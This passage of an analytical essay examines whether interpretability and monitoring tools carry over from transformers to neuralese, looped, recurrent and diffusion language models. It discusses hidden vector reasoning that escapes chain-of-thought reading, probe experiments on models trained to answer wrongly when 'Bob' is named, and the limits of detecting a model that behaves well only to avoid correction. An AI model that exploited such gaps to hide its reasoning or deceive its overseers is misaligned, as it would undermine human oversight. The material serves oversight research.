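Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a company's models start to reason in "neuralese". In the scenario, a model passes its internal vectors from one step of reasoning to the next instead of turning each step into words. It can do this for any number of steps, and people see only numbers they don't know how to read.

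A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is more limited than neuralese. It passes its vectors through the same layers a few times and then outputs a token. Its next step starts from that token and from stored keys and values, which are no deeper than those of an ordinary transformer with the same total depth. With neuralese, the hidden depth grows with the length of the reasoning. A model that runs 200 layers per token and passes its final vector forward 1,000 times could run 200,000 layers in a row without outputting any text.

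Kimi K3's recurrent layers also carry a state from token to token. But each state stays within its own layer and follows a simple update rule, which leaves much less room for long hidden reasoning.

The full-bandwidth transformer, a small experiment from August 2026, mixes each token's final vector with the embedding of the token it has just chosen and uses the result as the next input. In a billion-parameter base model, this shortened the written reasoning on a set of math problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether making the model bigger would also have shortened its reasoning.

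Redwood Research has proposed measuring this difference with NLS depth, the amount of serial computation that can take place between points where information has to pass through natural language. Redwood argues that NLS depth separates today's models, even much larger versions of them, from scaled-up full-bandwidth transformers, and it wants people to track it.

The boundary depends on details beyond the loop count, such as how the model caches keys and values. Suppose a model loops ten times but saves memory by keeping only five sets of keys and values per token, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. During its own loop 1, the next token then reads the results of the previous token's loop 6. It can build on them and store a deeper result for the token after it. The chain gains about five loops with every token, or about 500 after 100 tokens, even if those tokens are filler. Huginn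 has a memory-saving option of this kind. It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether he was counting depth per token or over a whole answer, and for a model with a shared cache the two could be very different.

Training has been the main obstacle to full neuralese. If each token's input includes the previous token's final vector, the model has to process tokens one at a time, so a 10,000-token document takes 10,000 sequential passes. That gives up the parallel training that helped the transformer overtake recurrent networks. Alexander adds that models learned to reason in words partly by reading how people do it, and that no such examples exist for reasoning in vectors.

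Reinforcement learning weakens the first of these obstacles. A model that practises on problems already has to write its attempts one token at a time, so passing a vector along as well would slow it down far less than it would in pre-training. The LessWrong writer argued in 2025 that recurrent designs would become more practical as developers moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and now wonders whether that shift explains the timing of loops' arrival. The same shift would help neuralese more than loops, since a looped model could already train in parallel.

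## Could text diffusion replace word-by-word generation?

Text diffusion produces many tokens at once, which could speed up coding agents and the practice attempts that models write during reinforcement learning. The fastest diffusion models write more than 1,000 tokens per second, and their developers compare them with the small, fast models that large companies sell alongside their flagships. Diffusion models are still much less capable than the flagships. The claim that they learn more from scarce data looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

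### Filling in the blanks

The most common kind, masked diffusion, trains a network to restore missing words. For each training text, the program picks a rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts all the hidden tokens at once, using whatever is still visible on either side. If x is the original text and z is the version with gaps, training minimises

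$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}-\log p(x_i\mid z)\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the random choices, and each term is large when the network gives the right token a low probability. Dividing by the rate t stops texts with many hidden tokens from dominating the average. In an eight-token text, two tokens are hidden on average at a rate of 0.25 and six at a rate of 0.75, but dividing by the rate gives eight in both cases. The rate is random because the network has to handle every stage of generation, from a fully hidden text to a nearly finished one.

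To write something, the program starts with nothing but gaps and runs the network several times. Each time, the network predicts every missing token, and the program keeps only the predictions with the highest confidence. Suppose a user asks what the owl did:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ |
| Pass 1 | _ | owl | _ | _ | squirrel | _ | _ | _ |
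| Pass 2 | The | owl | caught | the | squirrel | _ | _ | _ |
| Pass 3 | The | owl | caught | the | squirrel | by | its | tail |

A left-to-right model would need eight passes. But tokens filled in on the same pass can't depend on one another. Suppose that before pass 3 the network gives "by its tail" and "with sharp claws" a probability of ½ each. If the program samples the three positions separately, it gets one of those endings only a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), and otherwise a mixture like "by sharp tail". Using more passes reduces such errors but takes longer.

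Plain masked diffusion can't correct "sharp" afterwards. Some models avoid this problem by hiding low-confidence tokens again. DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model Google released in June 2026, uses uniform-state diffusion, which starts from random tokens instead of gaps and can change any of them on any pass. Google's developer guide, *DiffusionGemma*, demonstrates this on a Sudoku. The standard model couldn't solve it in 48 passes, but a specially trained version solved it in 12.

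Text diffusion doesn't require a particular network architecture. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola et al., 2026) notes that researchers have used a transformer for text and a state-space model for DNA. For language, the network is nearly always a transformer whose tokens can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Text diffusion therefore changes the order of generation but usually keeps the attention layers, so researchers can still probe and steer the activations, though whether the model counts as a transformer depends on the test used.

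Most large diffusion models also generate text partly from left to right. Plain diffusion requires the length of the text to be set in advance, and it can't reuse a KV cache because every token's keys and values change as the gaps are filled. Block diffusion solves both problems by generating blocks from left to right and using diffusion only within each block. With one token per block, this would be ordinary word-by-word generation. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, and other models use blocks of 4 to 32.

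Like a looped transformer, DiffusionGemma carries some of its internal vectors from one pass to the next, because the half-finished text doesn't contain everything the network has computed.

### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, showed that masked diffusion could work at a useful size. Its successor, iLLaDA, is the same size but was trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, this raised the average score on eight tests from 51.1 to 63.9, just above the 63.3 of Qwen2.5 7B, an older left-to-right model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. iLLaDA's developers attribute the gap to its lack of reinforcement learning.

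*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the design to 100 billion parameters, the largest known size of any diffusion language model. Kimi K3 is 28 times as large.

DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison because Google built it from a Gemma 4 model of the same size, 26 billion parameters. In Google's tests, DiffusionGemma produced 1,107 tokens per second to Gemma 4's 303, but scored lower on all six measures of quality (The Decoder, *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*).

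The start-up Inception probably makes the strongest commercial diffusion models. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* compares Mercury 2, from February 2026, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercury 2 did better on AIME, a mathematics competition (91 against 78), but much worse on difficult science questions (74 against 90), programming (67 against 91) and using tools (53 against 80). Gemini 3 Flash was a fast, cheap model, not Google's best.

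Inception released Mercury 3 in October. The model is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, accepts a million tokens of context and still generates 1,068 tokens per second, according to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*. Inception says the model beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on some tests. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* points out that these rivals are light, fast models and that the results come from Inception itself.

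Diffusion models have therefore improved without getting much closer to the frontier. In May 2025, Google's Gemini Diffusion was about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the company's smallest models at the time. Seventeen months later, the best diffusion model still competes with small models. Those have improved enormously, so diffusion has made real progress, but left-to-right models have improved just as much.

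### When data run short

Developers may run out of good text before they run out of chips, and would then have to train on the same text many times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right ones to see which perform better when text is repeated. With 100 million different tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, and further training made it worse because it began to memorise. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

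They estimated how much repeated data is worth with the formula

$$D'=U\left[1+R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of different tokens, E is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. R measures how slowly repetition loses its value, and was about 31 for left-to-right models and 500 for diffusion models. A hundred passes are then as useful as about 31 times the original amount of data for a left-to-right model and 91 times for a diffusion model. This is probably because diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, so the network rarely trains on the same prediction problem twice.

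Diffusion needs a lot of compute to benefit from this. The amount at which it overtakes left-to-right training grows as $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the amount of text, so ten times as much text raises it about 150-fold. For 100 million tokens, the fitted curve gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. For 10 trillion tokens, it gives 3.5 × 10³⁰, more than half a million times the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on that text once. A curve extended that far is unreliable, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage is more relevant to fields with little data, such as robotics, than to general language models.

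Even there, left-to-right models may not need diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a standard setting for weight decay, which discourages memorisation by keeping a network's weights small. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the result at that setting, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for left-to-right. With much stronger weight decay on both, diffusion improved to 3.48 and left-to-right to 3.42. That removed the large gap and left the two roughly tied, since the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on its true loss.

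Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, got a similar result by another method. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. Diffusion averaged 48.1 on six tests, while ordinary left-to-right training averaged 46.8. But a left-to-right model reached 51.3 when its feed-forward blocks used dropout, an old technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

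Left-to-right models can also train on altered text, as diffusion models do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced some input tokens with random ones, reversed some of the texts, and sometimes trained the model to predict a few tokens further ahead (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). This cut a small model's best loss from 4.02 to 3.81, and the trained model still wrote from left to right.

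Prabhudesai and colleagues tried hiding tokens and using dropout in the attention layers, and neither helped their left-to-right models. So the details of the technique matter, and all these experiments were small. But a developer short of data would surely try stronger weight decay before switching from left-to-right generation to diffusion.

### The cost of training

According to an often-quoted 2024 estimate, diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute as left-to-right generation to reach the same loss. Two plausible reasons are that diffusion learns only from the hidden tokens, which are about half of all tokens on average, and that it has to learn to predict tokens in many different orders.

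Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check the 16x estimate. Using a similar method, they found a gap of 17.8x. But that method scores a diffusion model on filling in missing text in a random order, whereas in use the model fills in its most confident predictions first. Scoring the same models in that order reduced the gap to 12.8x.

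The gap shrank further when the team generated text in blocks and split the network into two parts, one to process the finished text and the other to fill in the current block. It fell to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 with blocks of 8 and 3.0 with blocks of 4.

Much of this improvement comes from making diffusion more like left-to-right generation. The gap also didn't close as training runs got larger, at least over the small range Wang and colleagues tested. Even a threefold cost is far too much for a flagship model, since developers consider a saving of 15–20% worth having.

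However, developers can avoid most of the cost by training a model from left to right and then converting it. Google did this with DiffusionGemma and Nvidia with its Nemotron diffusion models. Conversion also works for continuous diffusion, which adds noise to the embeddings instead of hiding tokens. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Mardani (2026) started from left-to-right weights and reached results competitive with other diffusion models at up to 8 billion parameters. But left-to-right training remains the first and most expensive step in this approach.

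### One user or thousands

Diffusion is fast for a single user because it uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. To produce a token, a graphics processor must read the model's weights from memory, and an Nvidia H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Wang and colleagues explain that a model serving B users at once in blocks of b tokens does roughly B × b operations per byte read. With one user, a left-to-right model does about one, leaving the chip mostly idle, while a diffusion model with blocks of 256 tokens does about 256.

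But a left-to-right model serving 256 users at once also processes about 256 tokens per pass. That keeps the chip busy, so diffusion's repeated passes become a disadvantage. If a block of 256 tokens takes 16 passes, the network processes every position 16 times, whereas a left-to-right model processes each one once. Smaller blocks and fewer passes help, but they reduce speed or quality.

Left-to-right models are also getting faster for single users. Gemma 4 models reach 190–440 tokens per second on an H100 when they predict several tokens ahead and then check them. This reduces DiffusionGemma's speed advantage from about 3.7 times to as little as 2.5 times.

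Inception's price for Mercury 2 is the best evidence that text diffusion isn't prohibitively expensive to serve. Inception charged $0.75 per million output tokens, a quarter of Google's price for Gemini 3 Flash. The start-up may have been selling at a loss to win customers, and Mercury 2 may be a smaller model, but such a low price would still be surprising if serving costs were prohibitive.

### Learning to reason

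Reinforcement learning has been another obstacle. The usual methods make good answers more likely, which requires calculating the probability that the model would write a given answer. For a left-to-right model, this is the product of the token probabilities. But a diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes, and the probabilities of all of them would have to be added up. Eight tokens filled in one at a time allow 8! = 40,320 orders, and a long answer allows far too many to sum. Kuleshov and colleagues describe several ways to estimate the probability instead.

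Mercury 2's score on AIME suggests that diffusion models can reason reasonably well. Open models have further to go, and iLLaDA sometimes gets stuck in loops on harder problems. Reinforcement learning is now an obstacle for diffusion, but it could become a reason to use it if the estimates become good enough, because a model that writes faster gets more practice in the same time. The gain would probably be smaller than the single-user speeds suggest, since a training run generates many attempts at once and already keeps its chips busy. Diffusion would help most near the end of each batch, when only a few long attempts remain.

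Developers may not have to choose between diffusion and word-by-word generation. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can write from left to right, use diffusion, or draft several tokens in parallel and then check them in order. A company could add such a mode to its flagship model and use it only when few users are waiting. Outsiders might not notice. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam, 2026) acknowledges that closed models could already contain diffusion components.

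## What each change would do to white-box methods

Users might never notice if a closed model used text diffusion for some of its answers, but anyone studying its activations would. How much of their work they would have to redo depends on both the tool and the change. Researchers have moved probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to recurrent models without much difficulty, though almost always to small ones. Loops and Attention Residuals cause more trouble. The first results on a new architecture have mostly appeared within a year of its release, which is fast for research but slow if a company redesigns its flagship model every few months.

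### What each tool assumes

Gradient-based training assumes the least. It needs only a differentiable model, which recurrent, looped and diffusion models all are.

A probe needs a vector that researchers can record at a fixed place, such as the residual stream after layer 20, and that represents things the same way each time. Steering needs this too, and it also needs the later layers to respond when researchers add to that vector. A sparse autoencoder needs a very large number of activations from one place, because it learns a single dictionary for all of them. If the structure of those activations changes, as it might from one loop to the next, one dictionary may not fit them all.

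Lenses translate a model's unfinished computation into words. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's final matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a small learned correction for each layer. Both work best when every layer adds to a running total, because the unfinished total then resembles the finished one.

Direct attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the layers. Let $v_i$ be what layer i adds to the residual stream, and u the output vector for the token "tail". If we hold the final rescaling fixed, the score for "tail" is proportional to

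$$u\cdot\sum_i v_i=\sum_i u\cdot v_i$$

so layer i contributed $u\cdot v_i$. In a related method, edge patching, the researcher tests whether one layer matters to one later layer by replacing the later layer's input h with $h-v_i+v_i'$, where $v_i'$ is what layer i produced for a different prompt. Both methods need layer outputs that add up.

Attention maps require a model that uses attention. For each token, they show the weight on every earlier token. In a knock-out experiment, the researcher cuts the connection between two tokens to see whether it mattered.

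### Mamba, a model with no attention

A pure Mamba model is at level 5 of this reference's scale, so it is a demanding test for white-box methods. In one of the first studies, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several transformer methods on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and on RWKV, another recurrent design, with up to 7 billion. Nora Belrose's argument for optimism depends on white-box access.

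They made steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a survival instinct. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. They also steered the recurrent state directly. When they added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state just before its reply, the model responded in French to a request for a story about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two.

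To test the probes, the team trained 11 versions of each model to give wrong answers when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and right ones when it mentioned "Alice". They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the activations still held the right answer. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A simple probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. Logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76–0.82 against 0.81–0.85 on the transformer.

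Researchers have also edited facts in Mamba. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used a method that changes a fact by adding a small correction to one matrix. For example, an edit can make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is president of England while it still answers correctly about Joe Biden. In a transformer, researchers apply this method to a feed-forward block. Mamba has no such blocks, so the team tried three other matrices in each layer, using 2,000 test facts. Edits to any of the three worked over a range of early and middle layers, and they worked best on the matrix that writes a layer's result into the residual stream.

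Attention knock-out transferred only partly to Mamba. A Mamba layer mixes neighbouring tokens and applies a nonlinear function before updating its state, which makes it hard to remove one token's influence on just one later token. Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from reaching all later tokens at once.

Researchers can still calculate something like an attention map for the recurrent part of a layer. The usual updates have the form $S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}v_t$, where the matrix $A_t$ handles fading and overwriting. Expanding this step by step gives

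$$o_t=q_tS_t=\sum_{i\le t}m_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad m_{t,i}=\beta_i\,q_tA_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1}k_i^{\top}$$

Each $m_{t,i}$ is a single number, the weight of token i in the output for token t. If the state halves at every step and the query matches a key perfectly, a token three steps back has a weight of 0.125. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. The mixing of neighbouring tokens that hampered the knock-outs happens before these weights apply, so they don't capture it.

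Tracing a whole circuit is harder than fitting a probe. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a task already worked out in a transformer. Given a prompt that introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", the model should answer "Lucas". In a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, they found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. It shifts each name one position forward and stores each in such a simple form that they could replace one with another using averaged activations. Edge patching worked because Mamba, like a transformer, has a residual stream to which each layer adds its output. They found only part of the circuit and couldn't explain the shift.

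The most direct test of autoencoders is whether they find the same things in both architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained them on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and on Pythia, a transformer with 160 million. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for each entry in Pythia's dictionary, found the Mamba entry whose activity correlated best with it. The correlation averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that started from different random seeds and 0.81 between two dictionaries for the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The best matches were mostly simple entries, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. The team also saw the one-position shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found, which makes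 it less likely to be a quirk of one model.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features cluster near the top of a different similarity scale. That figure is suspiciously high, because even two dictionaries for the same model don't match that well. The models were again tiny.

### Hybrids and the state they carry

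The best evidence from models of a useful size comes from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, which are hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released autoencoders for every layer of seven models, four of them from Qwen3.5. The largest has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The team trained the autoencoders the same way for the hybrids as for the older Qwen3 transformers, and reports that almost all of them ended up with very few unused dictionary entries. That is good evidence that researchers can still usefully look for features in a hybrid's residual stream. The evidence on steering is weaker, because both worked examples, one of which stops a model from slipping into Chinese, use Qwen3.

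But the residual stream doesn't contain everything the model remembers. A recurrent layer also stores information in a state matrix, and an ordinary autoencoder produces vectors, which can't replace an update to that matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses an autoencoder with a dictionary of small matrices that have the same form as the layer's own updates. Each matrix is the product of two vectors, so storing it takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

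Young tested it on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters by replacing one of the layer's updates with an entry from the dictionary. This disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. Deletion is a low bar, but a formula also predicted the effects well. If someone adds a small update made from a key a and a value b, the score of a token with output vector u should later change by about

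$$\Delta\approx G\,(q\cdot a)(b\cdot u)$$

Here q is the later query, and G is the share of the update that survives the fading. Across eight dictionary entries, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. The formula is roughly the recurrent memory's equivalent of direct attribution in the residual stream.

The replacement test gave chance-level results on the 4-billion-parameter model. Dictionaries that started from different seeds also shared fewer than 1% of their entries, so a label on one entry might not survive retraining. Young describes the state edits as apparently the first of their kind in such layers, but this overlooks the state steering by Paulo and colleagues two years earlier. Researchers will take longer to adapt to new designs if they overlook earlier results.

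Maps of the remaining attention layers can also be misleading. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids, softmax attention does the look-up but linear attention helps build the query. A researcher with only the attention maps could see that the model looked up a phone number, but not why it did so.

None of these studies covers Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters as the largest hybrid in *Qwen-Scope*.

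### Loops

Ordinary recording software can fail on a looped model without warning. It usually stores each layer's output, so when the same layer runs four times, the software may keep only the last result. Wang and Reid (2026) avoided this in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* by treating each pass through a layer as a separate layer.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to read the reasoning of Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, on arithmetic with one-digit numbers. They ran its four core layers 16 times and decoded every intermediate vector both with the logit lens and by passing it through the model's two exit layers. The results were very different. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the exit layers gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and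 the exit layers gave words such as "answer". Someone using only one method could easily have concluded that half the model was doing nothing relevant.

The team then looked for hidden steps. If the model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. In 67 problems that Huginn got right, both numbers became more prominent together in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. There may have been little hidden reasoning to find, since Huginn solved only 19% of the full set of problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems without written steps rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

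Wang and Reid had more success with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an early vector changes a later one, averaged over many prompts:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{later}}}{\partial h_{\text{earlier}}}\right]$$

They used 1,000 short passages to fit lenses for Huginn and for the larger Ouro model, which has four loops. One prompt was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first loop, the lens gave words such as "footwear". In the second, it gave "Italy", which is not in the prompt.

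A single lens can't track a concept such as "Italy" from one Ouro loop to the next. Ouro is trained so that the vector at the end of each loop can be read as a prediction, so each loop converts its conclusions into that form and the next loop encodes them again. This also affects steering, since an edit has to continue through every remaining loop or Ouro tends to reconstruct the original idea. In Huginn, reading and editing work only over a stretch of about two loops. Redirecting a concept that Huginn had computed itself led it to name the new concept 98% of the time, but inserting a concept from outside never did so in 97 attempts.

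Looping also makes fitting lenses easier. Two Huginn lenses fitted separately for different loops were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9991), so researchers can fit a lens for one loop and use it for the others. On Ouro, the match was good but not exact.

Wang and Reid used Qwen3.6-27B as their comparison model and treated it as a standard transformer, but its predecessor, Qwen3.5, is a hybrid. If Qwen3.6 has the same kind of layers, the Jacobian lens already works on a hybrid with 27 billion parameters, but their baseline is not a standard transformer.

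Ouro and Huginn also belong to different families. Ouro repeats its whole stack, while Huginn repeats only its core layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) notes that there are still few detailed comparisons of the two families' mechanisms. If GPT-6 Astra loops at all, outsiders don't know which family it resembles, so they can't tell how long a steering edit would have to last.

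### Why Attention Residuals break simple attribution

Attention Residuals let each sublayer set its own softmax weights for the outputs of earlier sublayers. The same output can then make up 60% of the input to one sublayer and 5% of the input to the next, so it no longer has a single contribution that researchers can measure.

Suppose a sublayer combines two earlier outputs, A and B, and we care about one direction in its input. A has 4 units in that direction and B has 2. A standard transformer adds them, so the total is 6, and removing A leaves 2. Now suppose a softmax sets the weights, and both outputs have a score of 1. Each gets a weight of 0.50, so the total is 3, and simple attribution assigns 2 of it to A. But if we set A to zero, its score falls to 0 and B's weight rises to 0.73. The total is then 1.46, so removing A lowers it by 1.54 instead of 2, because B's larger weight makes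 up for part of the loss.

The subtraction in edge patching fails for the same reason, since replacing $v_i$ changes the weight of every other output. Researchers could easily recompute the softmax after each replacement, because the design keeps the earlier outputs separate. They could also hold the weights fixed, attribute only the content, and study the weights separately. Elhage and colleagues similarly split an attention head into where it takes information from and what it moves. Both fixes are plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of them. The grouped version that Moonshot developed for large models complicates attribution further because it sums the outputs within each group before the softmax.

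Probes should be less affected, because each sublayer still receives one vector per token. A steering vector might fail in an unfamiliar way if adding it to an early output lowers that output's weight later on.

### Diffusion, and weights that keep changing

In a text diffusion model, a position may have only gaps around it on the first pass and a nearly finished sentence around it on the last. A probe fitted on finished text may therefore fail on early passes, and a later pass might undo a steering edit. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, so white-box work on these models has at least begun.

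Weights that keep changing as the model learns would be harder to deal with. A probe might be out of date within days, and refitting it would take fresh labelled examples each time. Developers could run a fixed set of test statements after every update and refit the probe when its score drops. That would catch a general decline but could miss a change in what the model has learned about a subject the test set doesn't cover.

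### The tools against the changes

In the table, "unchanged" means the tool works as it does on an ordinary transformer. "Retrain" means the same method works once researchers fit it to the new model, as they must for every new transformer. "New method" means the method has to change. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the design but that none of the studies above has tested, and "untested" means the design alone doesn't settle the matter.

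| Change | Gradient training | Probes | Steering vectors | Autoencoders | Additive attribution | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered attention | Unchanged | Retrain* | Retrain* | Retrain* | Unchanged* | Unchanged* |
| 2. Mostly recurrent layers | Unchanged | Retrain* | Retrain* | Retrain | Unchanged* | New method |
| 3. Loops | Unchanged | Retrain | New method | Untested | Untested | Unchanged |
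| 3. Attention Residuals | Unchanged | Retrain* | Untested | Untested | New method* | Unchanged* |
| 4. Text diffusion | Unchanged | Untested | Untested | Retrain | Unchanged* | Unchanged* |
| 5. No attention | Unchanged | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain | Unchanged | New method |
| 5. Weights that keep learning | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The conclusion about autoencoders for recurrent layers applies only to the residual stream, because the state inside those layers needs a method like Young's. For text diffusion, additive attribution and attention maps cover only one pass at a time.

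Pure Mamba models are the most radical departure from the transformer that researchers have tested in any detail, yet they are fairly easy to study because they keep the residual stream, which most of the tools depend on. Attention Residuals leave every attention layer in place but may do more damage to attribution than Mamba does. Kimi K3 has both recurrent layers and Attention Residuals, so its row in the table would combine two of the others, and nobody has published a test of that combination.

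### How long rebuilding takes

The next table gives the approximate time from a model's release to the first known results with each kind of tool.

| Model | Release | Probes or lenses | Steering | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Huginn (looped) | February 2025 | At release | 19 months | None known |
| Ouro (looped) | October 2025 | 9 months | 9 months | None known |
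| LLaDA (text diffusion) | February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 (hybrid) | February 2026 | Unclear | 3 months | 3 months |

The date for Ouro comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which trains probes and small steering adapters on a version of the model. Earlier work may exist for any of these, so the figures are upper limits on the time to a first result.

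The original tools took much longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first autoencoders for models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024, seven years after the transformer came out. Most of that time went into inventing the method, which researchers don't have to do again for each new architecture.

A reasonable guess is that the first probes for the next new design will take a few months, and the first autoencoders three months to a year. Reliable tools for a frontier model would take longer. Mamba's dictionary took ten months and was for a model with 130 million parameters, and Young's replacement test no longer worked at 4 billion. A company moving as fast as Moonshot did from K3 to K3.1 Pro could release three more versions in ten months.

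The delay should be shorter for the developer. Alibaba, which had its own models, data and chips, published autoencoders for Qwen3.5 within about three months. A developer could also train them before release. Outsiders have to wait for the weights, which they may never get for closed models.

### Were the tools good enough before?

Successful transfer is less reassuring if the methods were already too weak. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only to avoid correction. They also list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

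The transfer studies support this worry, because the methods' weaknesses carried over along with the methods. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, steering had almost no effect on sycophancy in either Mamba or the transformer. A probe that scores 0.78 still ranks the false case above the true one 22 times in 100, far too often for a monitor that must check millions of answers. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes did little better than guessing on both models.

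A change of architecture would take time away from improving present tools, even if losing them would do little harm today because they can't detect a deceptive transformer. A team that spends six months getting its autoencoders to work on a new kind of layer has six months less to find out why different seeds produce different dictionaries. Losing the tools would also matter for uses other than detecting deception. A company can benefit from switching off a direction that makes its model drift into Chinese, even if the same method would never detect careful deception by a model.

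### If the reasoning is no longer written down

People can read a chain of thought without any white-box tools. If a model did more of its reasoning in its activations, researchers would need those tools to recover it, and the tools aren't close to being able to do that. The Jacobian lens can find "Italy" halfway through a riddle. On the sum 47 + 38, it showed "eighty" at the end of Ouro's second loop, but the answer only in the fourth. A list of likely words is enough to follow a two-step problem, but it would be a poor record of a plan with hundreds of steps, where the order and the reasons matter.

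The loss may be small for now, because Huginn performed very poorly without written reasoning and most later looped models use far fewer loops. The loss would be greater with a larger model that reasoned well without writing its reasoning out. Neither Huginn nor Ouro is capable enough to show how well a lens would work on such a model.

A model can also lose attention layers without losing written reasoning, and vice versa. Kimi K3 still writes out its reasoning despite its recurrent layers, while a model that passed vectors from token to token could keep all its attention layers and write much less. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on written reasoning, and they could have done the same with a model like K3, even without usable attention maps. With a model that reasoned in vectors, they would have had to depend on probes and lenses that have so far worked mainly on short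 riddles and simple sums.

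## How soon a break could come, set against AI timelines

Researchers could need a year or more to rebuild their tools for a new architecture, so a break five years before transformative AI would do much less harm than one six months before it. Nobody can predict either date well. Published odds that the transformer survives to a given point range from 31% to 98%, and in November 2026 one group of forecasters moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher about a year earlier, largely because of a single report. The numbers are still useful for identifying the assumptions that matter most, which are how soon transformative AI arrives and whether transformers can reach it.

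### The published odds

In this table, every figure is the chance that the transformer survives.

| Question | Odds | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: leads most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | 98% | Autumn 2025 | 19 |
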